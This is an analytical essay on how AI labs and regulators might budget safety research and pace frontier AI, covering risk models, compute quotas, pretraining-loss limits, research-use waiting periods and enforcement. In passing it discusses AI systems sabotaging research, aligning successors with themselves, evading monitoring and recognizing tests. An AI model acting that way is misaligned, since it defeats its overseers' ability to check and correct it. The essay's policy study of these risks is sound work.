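At the reference share, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns some things by studying the models it has deployed. The other half depends on dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up overall learning by only about a fifth.

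Knowledge then reduces the monthly danger:

danger = (danger from use + danger from training) × e^(−*S*)

The danger from use builds up for as long as the lab runs a model of a given capability. The danger from training depends on how much more capable the next model is. The stock of knowledge lowers both dangers for all later models. In the companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates that a year of safety work at the reference share reduces later danger to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

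In Gan's next scenario, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, about two months' worth, and capability research stays at 50 percent.

| Schedule | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Higher constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% halfway through | 51.0% |

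When the reference probability is 25 percent, the twelve-stage schedule lowers it to about 14 percent. Changing the share just once, at the right time, gets most of the benefit of varying it. In the two-stage schedule, the switch comes when *F* reaches 0.3, about 12 months into the 18 by Gan's equations, so "early" spending here means heavy spending for the first year.

### What the probabilities rest on

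The risk inputs are assumptions based on judgment. Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group judged that a stricter regulatory regime for labs would reduce the probability to 40 percent. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research to match the group's estimate. Gan also added the lower 25 percent case. The twelve-stage schedule removes about half of the total risk in both cases, so the relative reduction depends less on the starting risk than the reduction in percentage points does.

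Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because a very capable AI still under human control can help align its successors. When Gan lets the danger continue afterward, the probability of catastrophe under the chosen constant share is 99 percent, so safety spending during the takeoff is far from enough in that case.

Even in the baseline, the returns on safety spending fall steeply. If customers gave up 69 percent of their services, the best twelve-stage schedule would still leave a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Letting the lab also slow its capability research would lower this to 21 percent. In these models and those of the companion paper, a lab's speed matters more than the share it spends on safety. Gan finds in the companion paper that requiring three competing labs to spend 25 percent on safety reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent,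 while a common rule that makes them all develop much more slowly reduces it to 4.1 percent.

The extra safety compute can come from capability research or from customers. Moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays the end of the takeoff by about three days, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. In the baseline, this removes 25 percent more danger than taking the point from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the takeoff ends.

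Gan finds that the resources for more safety work should come from capability research, regardless of what customers can use later, if that research initially takes more than 64 percent of a lab's compute. According to its accounts, Anthropic spends at least 73 percent of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that it should slow capability research to fund more safety work. But that 73 percent also includes serving free users and the company's internal use, so the share spent on research could be below 64 percent.

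### Committing to a share in advance

A regulator may have to set the share spent on safety before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tested 13 cases that varied how productive safety research was or how well lessons from weaker models carried over to stronger ones. In the ten cases where safety work didn't also advance capability, a constant share chosen in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant share chosen with full knowledge.

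In the other cases, the difference reached 5.9 points. When safety work also improves models, customers lose less from it than the regulator expected, so the regulator could have required more. The regulator would have avoided the 5.9-point loss if it had known whether this overlap existed, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not have changed the loss. The difficulty of classifying research that serves both purposes therefore affects how large the safety share should be, as well as whether a lab has met it.

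The result compares constant shares only with one another. The higher constant share in the table still leaves the risk 6.7 points above that of the twelve-stage schedule. Uncertainty about safety research is therefore a poor reason to refuse to commit to a number, but a regulator that can commit to a schedule should do so.

### Growth models and the value of life

In models of economic growth, safety's share often rises over time, whereas in Gan it falls relative to customers' share. In these growth models, as people get richer, another dollar adds less to their well-being, while staying alive to enjoy their wealth becomes worth more. In a 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones, this can lead a society to accept slower growth in exchange for safety.

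Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, extended the model to catastrophes that could end civilization. The danger depends on total consumption, *C*, and total safety spending, *H*:

danger = constant × *C*^a / *H*^b

If a society devotes a fixed share of its resources to safety, *C* and *H* grow at the same rate in the long run. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.5, a tenfold increase in both *C* and *H* reduces the danger by about a fifth. If the values of *a* and *b* are reversed, the same increase raises the danger by about a quarter, and the danger keeps rising as the economy grows. A constant share holds the danger steady only if *a* and *b* are equal.

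A society that can adjust the share of resources it spends on safety raises that share as it gets richer. If a is moderately larger than b, danger can first rise and then fall, which Aschenbrenner describes as passing through a "time of perils". If a is much larger and research has sharply diminishing returns, catastrophe eventually happens however resources are allocated. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version, finds that where some risky technology already exists, faster growth can lower the total risk by bringing forward technical solutions and the wealth to pay for them.

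These models cover a whole society over the long run, so they don't really contradict Gan's advice for an 18-month takeoff. Gan also traces the difference to the model's assumptions that customers' services are equally valuable at every date, that the danger ends with the takeoff, and that safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount. Different assumptions could change the best schedule.

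Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates an actual share, though of national income instead of a lab's compute. The best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three quantities:

effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In this calculation, the risk of extinction is 1 percent, spending 1 percent more lowers that risk by 0.01 percent of its value, and an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. These values are deliberately cautious. In Jones' fuller baseline, spending is more effective, and the optimal amount is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, without counting future generations.

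The best share to spend on safety varied widely across 10 million simulations with different inputs. It averaged 8.1 percent, but was zero in a third of them because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. If the danger is five years away instead of 20, the best annual share rises from 10.2 to 16.9 percent. This gives some support to a formula that depends on how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive.

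In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner calculate that society should be willing to pay still more, at least 10 percent of consumption every year, even if the risk is at the bottom of the range that AI experts give. But they assume that the payment makes AI completely safe. Jones' calculation is more useful for setting a budget because it allows for spending that doesn't improve safety.

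None of this can determine what share of its spending a single lab should devote to safety. No lab could or should be expected to raise one percent of American GDP (about $850 per person each year) on its own. The growth models are better evidence that society as a whole spends too little. Jones notes that labs bear only part of the harm they might cause, and asks whether governments should tax GPUs to pay for safety research.

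### Where the required share might peak

The *safety tax* is the investment a technology needs to stay safe, relative to the investment in making it more powerful. It can change as the technology advances. Engineers solve some safety problems once and then apply the solution with little extra work, as they did with error-correcting codes for noisy signals. Other problems, such as computer security, need continuing work. If AI safety involves both kinds, the safety tax could rise while the main problems remain unsolved, then fall and settle at a lower level.

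One version of this account puts the peak risk at mildly to moderately superintelligent AI. Systems about as able as people would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, since labs would have far more resources and could watch for misbehavior. By the time systems were much stronger, researchers would probably have learned how to build them safely, with AI doing much of the work. Between these stages, AI might speed up capability research far more than safety research.

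The curve is a tentative judgment not based on data, but it shows a weakness in the formulas. Suppose the required share is 5 percent now, 30 percent at the peak and 10 percent afterward. A constant 15 percent would be too little at the peak and too much at other times. Under the level formula, the lab would have to keep spending more after the peak, when it needed less. A lab could also prepare by spending more than required before the peak, provided that what it learned still applied.

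### Early work or late work

The lead-time calculation supports starting work early, because some results will be useless if they arrive after the models they concern. An early result can also protect every later model, so Gan treats knowledge as a stock rather than something the lab buys again each month.

The case for waiting is that researchers will have better tools and more relevant things to study. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes an extreme version, for use if governments fail to agree on a global pause. The leading safety-minded labs would pause together for as long as they were ahead of less careful rivals, perhaps two months or six, and "burn the lead" by using that time for alignment research. They would wait until the last possible moment to pause, so that AI systems close to superintelligence could help. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and would prefer a global pause,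 but thinks it is hard to find a better plan if no global pause comes in time.

If AI made alignment research ten times as fast, two months at the end would be worth 20 months of ordinary work, but much less if researchers had to wait for chips to run experiments. They would also have to trust what their AI helpers produced before anyone knew how to align such systems, so someone would have to develop in advance the methods for checking the helpers.

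Doing safety work later lets researchers test real systems. Researchers studying only earlier models might not have looked for the failures that OpenAI found in its model for long-running tasks. Suppose half of what a lab learns this year still applies to next year's models, and AI doubles researchers' output by then. For those models, an hour of work now would be worth a quarter as much as an hour next year, though it would also help protect the models released in the meantime.

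Gan's finding in favor of early spending depends heavily on assumptions about this trade-off. In the baseline, lessons from weak models keep their full value for strong ones, and AI makes capability research ten times as productive without changing the productivity of dedicated safety research. Late safety spending would gain on customer service in the model only if safety research became more than about 3.2 times as productive over the takeoff. An increase of that size doesn't seem far-fetched if AI is automating research in general.

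The benefit of protecting later models also accounts for only part of Gan's result. In the reference scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so work that a lab finishes before then can still reduce most of it. Early spending looks good partly because customers give up little when compute is scarce and models are weaker. This advantage shrinks if more compute makes safety research more productive, as it does for much experimental work.

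The kind of safety work a lab funds probably matters more than when it funds it. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. AI agents are best suited to empirical research, since they can design and run experiments once someone has decided what to measure. Deciding what to measure is closer to conceptual work, which depends on judgment. Models did badly when METR asked them to design evaluations, so people can't count on handing that decision to AI soon.

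A lab should therefore start early on tests, security, conceptual research and ways to verify AI-generated results. It can delay some large experiments until agents can run them on the models that matter. The budget should still require a minimum amount of safety work every quarter. OpenAI's 2023 pledge left the timing open, and a lab with that freedom can always find a reason to postpone safety work and use the chips for something else.

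### What an outside funder should do

A lab can reassign chips from one quarter to the next, but a foundation pays for people who may have spent years learning a subject. If it takes six months to award a grant, another six to hire a team, and a year to do the research, the whole process takes two years. At the present pace, models' time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that time, so a foundation that waits for a model to cross a threshold before it starts funding the work will be much too late.

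A safety funder should use forecasts of the strongest lab's capabilities and choose work that will be useful over a wide range of capabilities. Methods for checking AI-generated research meet that standard better than a study of one current model's failures. Conceptual work suits outside researchers because it needs few chips and no access to unreleased models, while labs are better placed to do the late experiments.

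Since a foundation can't easily retrain its researchers when a forecast proves wrong, it should spread its grants over several topics. It can also reserve part of each grant for compute, which the team could later spend on whichever model or AI agents were best. This gives the funder some of a lab's flexibility without requiring researchers to change specialties.

Funders can also try to slow AI development. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated how to divide money and effort between the two, and their views moved much closer together as they exchanged arguments. Slowing AI makes existing safety projects more useful. If a slowdown lengthened the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven, models would advance about elevenfold during a two-year grant instead of a hundredfold. A foundation has to judge whether its money could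 cause any such slowdown, and a small one may be more certain of getting results from research.

Funding for AI safety may itself depend on AI companies' success. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how exposed safety funding is to a fall of about 80 percent in the value or revenue of frontier labs within two years. One commenter put the chance of such a fall above 10 percent. A foundation with $1 billion, including $800 million in AI shares, would have $360 million left if those shares fell 80 percent. The need for safety research might also shrink if AI progress had stalled, but share prices can collapse while models keep improving. A foundation that has promised researchers several years of support should therefore keep that money out of AI shares.

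## Compute quotas and training limits tied to capability

A required safety share doesn't limit what a lab does with the rest of its compute. A lab that must devote 15 percent to safety can use the other 85 percent to improve its models as fast as it can, and the faster they improve, the sooner each safety result goes out of date. *Pacing* means deliberately delaying AI systems above a given level of capability. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that labs also had to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier labs had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

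### Four options for the United States

About a week after the employees' statement, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for domestic regulation. The simplest, which the group sees as a stopgap, is a temporary *pause* on improving frontier models, including those that only a lab's own staff use. The government could enforce a pause by requiring labs to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave them with revenue but no chips for training. Labs could partly get around this by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could still find more efficient ways to run models.

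*Compute quotas* would let some training resume. Each lab would use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent to do safety research that it publishes, leaving no more than 5 percent for making models more capable. It could also donate the safety compute to outside nonprofits. Labs would agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, since either would make serving customers a form of research. Auditors with extensive access to the labs would check how the labs used their chips.

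In the week that Anthropic measured, safety research had about one chip for every 16 doing other research and development. Under the quotas, it would have at least five for every chip doing capability research. Some safety research would also improve capabilities, and the AI Futures Project assumes that this would be equivalent to putting another 5 percent of compute into capability research. In Gan's model, a lab needs four times the research compute to double its pace, so cutting the capability share from 50 percent to an effective 10 percent would slow progress by a factor of about 2.2.

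Regulators would adjust the minimums using a capability measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose a lab uses 5,000 of its 100,000 chips for capability research, and its scores are still rising faster than the regulator intended. Raising the customer minimum from 70 to 72 percent would reduce those 5,000 chips to 3,000. But with so few chips left for capability research, a small audit error could hide more of it than the quota allows. Larsen and Dean estimate an audit error of about 6 percent, which would be 6,000 chips if it applied to all compute.

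An *age limit* would bar labs from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, nine months is 2.5 doublings, so a lab's AI research assistants would have time horizons less than a fifth as long as the newest models'. This would delay when an AI system could sabotage research or align its successor with itself. It would also slow a lab most when AI was speeding up research most. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object, because if they are right, the limit will slow labs only a little.

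Finally, the government could set a *risk ceiling*. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations would cause an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a limit such as 1 percent per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the combined probability would be:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this risk is enormously high. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But in the group's example, the risk without such a regime is 75 percent.

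The group thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be best, because companies would benefit from anything that made them safer. They might switch to a safer method that was ten times less efficient, or withdraw a model they had caught misbehaving. A constant quota gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is more useful later, when AI can help with alignment. However, a risk ceiling depends on assessors' judgment. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Chip counts are harder to manipulate in either direction.

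The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the time a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They recommend testing a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent before then.

### Publishing safety research instead of classifying it

A quota for safety research normally requires someone to separate safety research from capability research, which is hard because much work serves both purposes. The AI Futures Project proposes counting compute toward the 25 percent if the lab publishes the code and results. A lab that used this compute to find a better training method would pay for all the chips and share the method with its competitors. Auditors would only have to check that the lab had published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose.

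Publication removes the competitive advantage from capability research, but not all of the benefit. Suppose a lab uses its safety compute to find a method that cuts its training costs by $300 million a year. Its rivals save money too, but the lab still keeps its $300 million, and it had to use the chips for published research anyway. A study of deception in AI systems might save it nothing. The incentive to do real safety work is therefore weaker than it first appears, especially for a lab that is behind and would welcome better methods for everyone.

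The proposal partly allows for the risk that labs will use the safety minimum for capabilities work. The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if all of it effectively went to capabilities. Regulators would raise it to 25 percent only once the published work seemed to be advancing safety without advancing capabilities too much.

The main drawback of publication is that it could make the safety research less useful. A lab wouldn't want to run experiments with its newest algorithms or production code if it had to publish them, so its researchers might study systems that differ from the ones that matter. The group would exempt some code in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for further redactions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the lab published any capability gains. But each exemption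 requires judging what is sensitive and what advances capabilities, which brings back some of the classification that publication was meant to avoid.

The AI Futures Project also considers an alternative without general publication. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the lab could gain by using any capability insights in its own models. Regulators would then adjust the minimum to allow for that gain. This would keep the research realistic, but it would depend much more on the auditors' technical skill.

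### How to calculate pretraining loss

Unlike quotas, which limit the inputs to AI research, some proposals limit the models it produces. The measure labs have debated most is *pretraining loss*, which shows how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens.

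Suppose two models read the word "Paris" and have to predict the rest of "Paris is the capital", one word at a time:

| Next word | Weaker model's probability | −ln | Stronger model's probability | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 20% | 1.61 | 25% | 1.39 |
| the | 50% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.51 |
| capital | 60% | 0.51 | 70% | 0.36 |
| **Average (loss)** | | **0.94** | | **0.75** |

The loss is also called log-perplexity. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is about 2.55 for the weaker model and 2.12 for the stronger one. The stronger model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.12 equally likely words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 100 percent would have a loss of zero.

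Loss has an advantage over training compute because it also reflects improvements in how efficiently a lab uses its chips. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks this makes loss a much better basis for pacing, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Kaplan notes that labs can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

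### OpenAI's 13 models

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 22, 2026) reports OpenAI's pretraining loss over time. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the data would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that OpenAI kept out of their training.

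*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the earlier rate and about 15 months at the later one. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

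OpenAI may partly have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent rate mixes new progress with delayed progress and may not last. Anthropic's data are consistent with this explanation. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the acceleration is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

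Neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a similar break in 2026. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, for example to work through a problem in many steps. Improving at this can raise benchmark scores even if the base model hardly improves. OpenAI's earlier record fits this account. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A regulator watching only OpenAI's loss would have seen almost no progress in 2024 and 2025, when the Epoch index and METR's time horizons were both speeding up.

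The measurement itself is also in doubt. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Ord also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, so a test on code would exaggerate their progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on code, web text and other material, and the choice of material made little difference to the results. That weakens the objection about code but doesn't rule out other flaws in OpenAI's data.

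### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross a limit until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone" (full passage quoted in Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Once developers reached the milestone, they could continue to the next limit.

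Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks labs may not be testing for them. Pachocki also expects current alignment checks to become less reliable and models to get better at recognizing tests. Loss is useful here because, unlike the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it doesn't require anyone to identify the dangerous ability in advance.

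Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges:

- Losses are hard to compare across labs.
- A loss figure doesn't correspond to any test result that tells a lab what to do.
- Loss misses progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach.

Labs' losses are hard to compare partly because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their predicted probabilities add up to 900 for each. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.90. If the other divides it into 1,300, its loss is 0.69, and it appears to be in the range that worries Pachocki. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple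 limit on loss per token would make them look more advanced. Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens fixes this, and OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment wouldn't be hard. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could also easily prepare a shared test set.

Choosing the limit is harder. A model with a loss of 0.70 has little left to gain from pretraining if the lowest possible loss is 0.65, but a great deal if it is 0.30. Nobody has derived the 0.70 limit from an estimate of danger. Larsen and colleagues aren't very concerned about this, because they think labs should slow down now whatever the lowest possible loss is. That is reasonable for people who already want a slowdown, but a regulator would have to explain to a lab why it must stop at 0.70 and not 0.65.

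### Progress that loss misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on December 4. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan sees three drawbacks in a limit on loss. The limit misses gains from reinforcement learning. A lab can change the measured loss by changing its training setup or test format. The limit could also push labs toward reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to make models stronger.

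Kaplan's figures make the first drawback clear. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The pattern at OpenAI is stronger:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

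Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models built on equally good base models, capability scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. That is 52 percent of the overall pace, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75. If the same holds at the frontier labs, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because labs would move staff and chips from pretraining to methods that were still allowed.

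Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that labs could create a superhuman AI researcher from current base models through later training alone. That system could then probably build smarter ones despite the limit, which is the outcome the limit was most needed to prevent.

Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other developers. Using several measures would cover more of what makes a model dangerous, and measuring evasion would show whether labs could still supervise their models. But labs would have to decide how to combine them. If crossing the threshold on any one measure triggered the limit, a lab would have to manipulate all of them to avoid it. If the labs used an average, a low score on one measure could offset a dangerous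 score on another. Measuring AI's effect on research would also require more openness than Anthropic allowed in METR's assessment.

### Gaming and unused progress

Pachocki names four objections, and Larsen and colleagues add two more. The first is that labs can game the measure. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z because it would give the correct token a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but a lab could also change how its model divides text into tokens, or train it to predict several tokens at once, and people might honestly disagree about whether this was cheating. The auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to see whether hidden abilities appeared.

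A lab can manipulate its pretraining loss more freely than its public benchmark scores, because customers don't choose models by their loss. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it is surely easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities a lab cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be simple but thought most other measures were easier to game.

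The other objection is that a limit creates an *overhang*, a store of progress that labs have made but not yet used, because labs would keep inventing better training methods while they waited. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a lab that waited 16 months would have methods four times as efficient, and its next large model could recover much of the delayed progress at once. A competitor could also steal the methods during the wait. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well as large training runs. Compute quotas have a similar problem, since a lab could quickly move its chips back to capability research if the rule ended.

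Despite these objections, Larsen and colleagues support even a simple limit on loss, provided a reasonable third party applies it. They think it would gain some time and create a standard labs could improve, though they consider other methods of pacing better.

### Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the labs, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for its own AI research.

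Besides pausing general releases, Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company also won't use a new frontier model for capability research during the first 14 days after training it. The wording still allows safety research with the model during that period.

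At the present rate of progress, the length of the wait determines how far a lab's research tools fall behind its newest model:

| Wait before research use | Growth in time horizons during the wait |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | 1.1 times |
| 60 days (low end of the proposed law) | 1.5 times |
| 90 days (high end of the proposed law) | 1.8 times |
| 9 months (AI Futures Project) | 5.7 times |

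The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) forecasts that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay, so it can start in January with better methods than it had in November.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to study the wait before new models can be used for research. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to every new model, but not much longer because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In September, Amodei had written that "an extra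 year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but neither wait would provide that much time.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer of a 14-day wait wholly inadequate. Even if self-improving AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach the critical level, which Häggström considers optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days. Amodei calls the wait a "first small step" but still opposes a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

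The criticism that the delay is too short is fair, since six weeks is only an eighth of a year-long safety project, but the experiment could still be a useful trial. A 90-day wait and a nine-month age limit both require a lab to separate capability research from everything else its staff do with a model. If Anthropic lets outside evaluators check how it does this for 14 days, regulators will learn whether they can enforce a longer wait.

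### Which proposals pay for safety

The proposals have different effects on safety investment:

| Proposal | Sets a safety budget? | Slows capability? | Requires a safety result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | No | Yes, it stops most progress | No |
| Compute quotas | Yes, 25% of all compute | Yes | No |
| Age limit on research models | No, unless combined with a quota | Yes | No |
| Risk ceiling | No | Only when the assessed risk is too high | Yes, a low enough risk |
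| Pachocki's common limits | No | Yes, mainly through pretraining | Yes, better understanding and monitoring |
| Kaplan's combined measures | No | Only if labs attach limits to them | Would track whether models can evade monitoring |
| Anthropic's delay and wait | No | Slightly | No, the minimum periods are fixed in advance |

Compute quotas are the only option that guarantees money for safety research, but a lab could meet them with research that achieved nothing. Shared training limits don't guarantee any money, but a lab at the limit couldn't train a stronger base model until the safety work succeeded, so it would have a commercial reason to pay for that work in advance. If a lab expected to reach the limit in eight months, but its present team needed twelve to build a good enough monitor, it would lose four months of training. A larger team that could finish in nine months would reduce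 the loss to one, and the lab would probably think the extra researchers were worth the money.

This incentive depends on a clear milestone and on someone outside the labs to judge whether they have reached it. Pachocki doesn't say who that would be. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon learn, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If that is right, a milestone that required such evidence could stop development for years, and labs would face great pressure to replace it with an easier one. A quota is easy to meet, but meeting it is little evidence of safety. It would make sense to combine the two, so that the quota reserves compute for research every quarter and the milestone tests whether the research has worked.

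### Labs and countries that don't join

The most common objection to pacing is that a developer that slows down loses ground to those that don't. *Pacing the Frontier*, which AI lab employees signed, says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic's delay, for example, doesn't bind OpenAI, Google or xAI. A federal law would solve this problem among American labs, but it wouldn't apply to Chinese ones.

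The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because much of China's progress comes from imitating American models and using American methods. If compute quotas slowed American progress by a factor of 2.2 while China continued at full speed, a six-month lead would last about 11 months, or longer if Chinese labs slowed down for lack of American models to copy. The United States could speed up again if China was about to take the lead. Domestic pacing could therefore gain useful time, but not much more than a year by the group's own estimate.

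Racing doesn't necessarily protect the lead either. American labs can't yet defend themselves against theft by a major state, so China could obtain a superhuman model soon after an American lab built it. Slowing capability research while improving security might leave the United States further ahead when it matters. Amodei also argues that the United States can restrain China in other ways and that its lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These arguments support a short slowdown better than a long one, because unused methods accumulate and somebody may steal them.

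Lifland believes that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, longer than any American lead can last. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Amodei seems to think that the right choices at home could make the risk very small. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, which a capability index can't settle.

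Competition is a much weaker objection to a safety budget than to pacing. In Gan's model, a lab that cut capability research from 50 to 45 percent of its compute and moved the difference to safety would slow its progress by only about 5 percent. If its rivals didn't do the same, it would fall behind by about two and a half weeks a year. Quotas that leave only 5 percent of compute for capability research would slow a lab far more, so they need a law or an agreement to support them.

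## Making commitments enforceable

A quota or training limit constrains a lab only if the lab loses more by breaking it than by keeping it. That requires somebody outside the lab with the authority to act, evidence of a breach and a large enough penalty. OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge came with none of these. American states, the European Union and federal agencies now have some power over labs' safety commitments, although none sets a safety budget.

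### Laws that hold labs to their own policies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires labs above its compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the lab defines capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

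The law still lets a lab choose what to promise. The lab can rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could make a revision as large as Anthropic's of February 2026.

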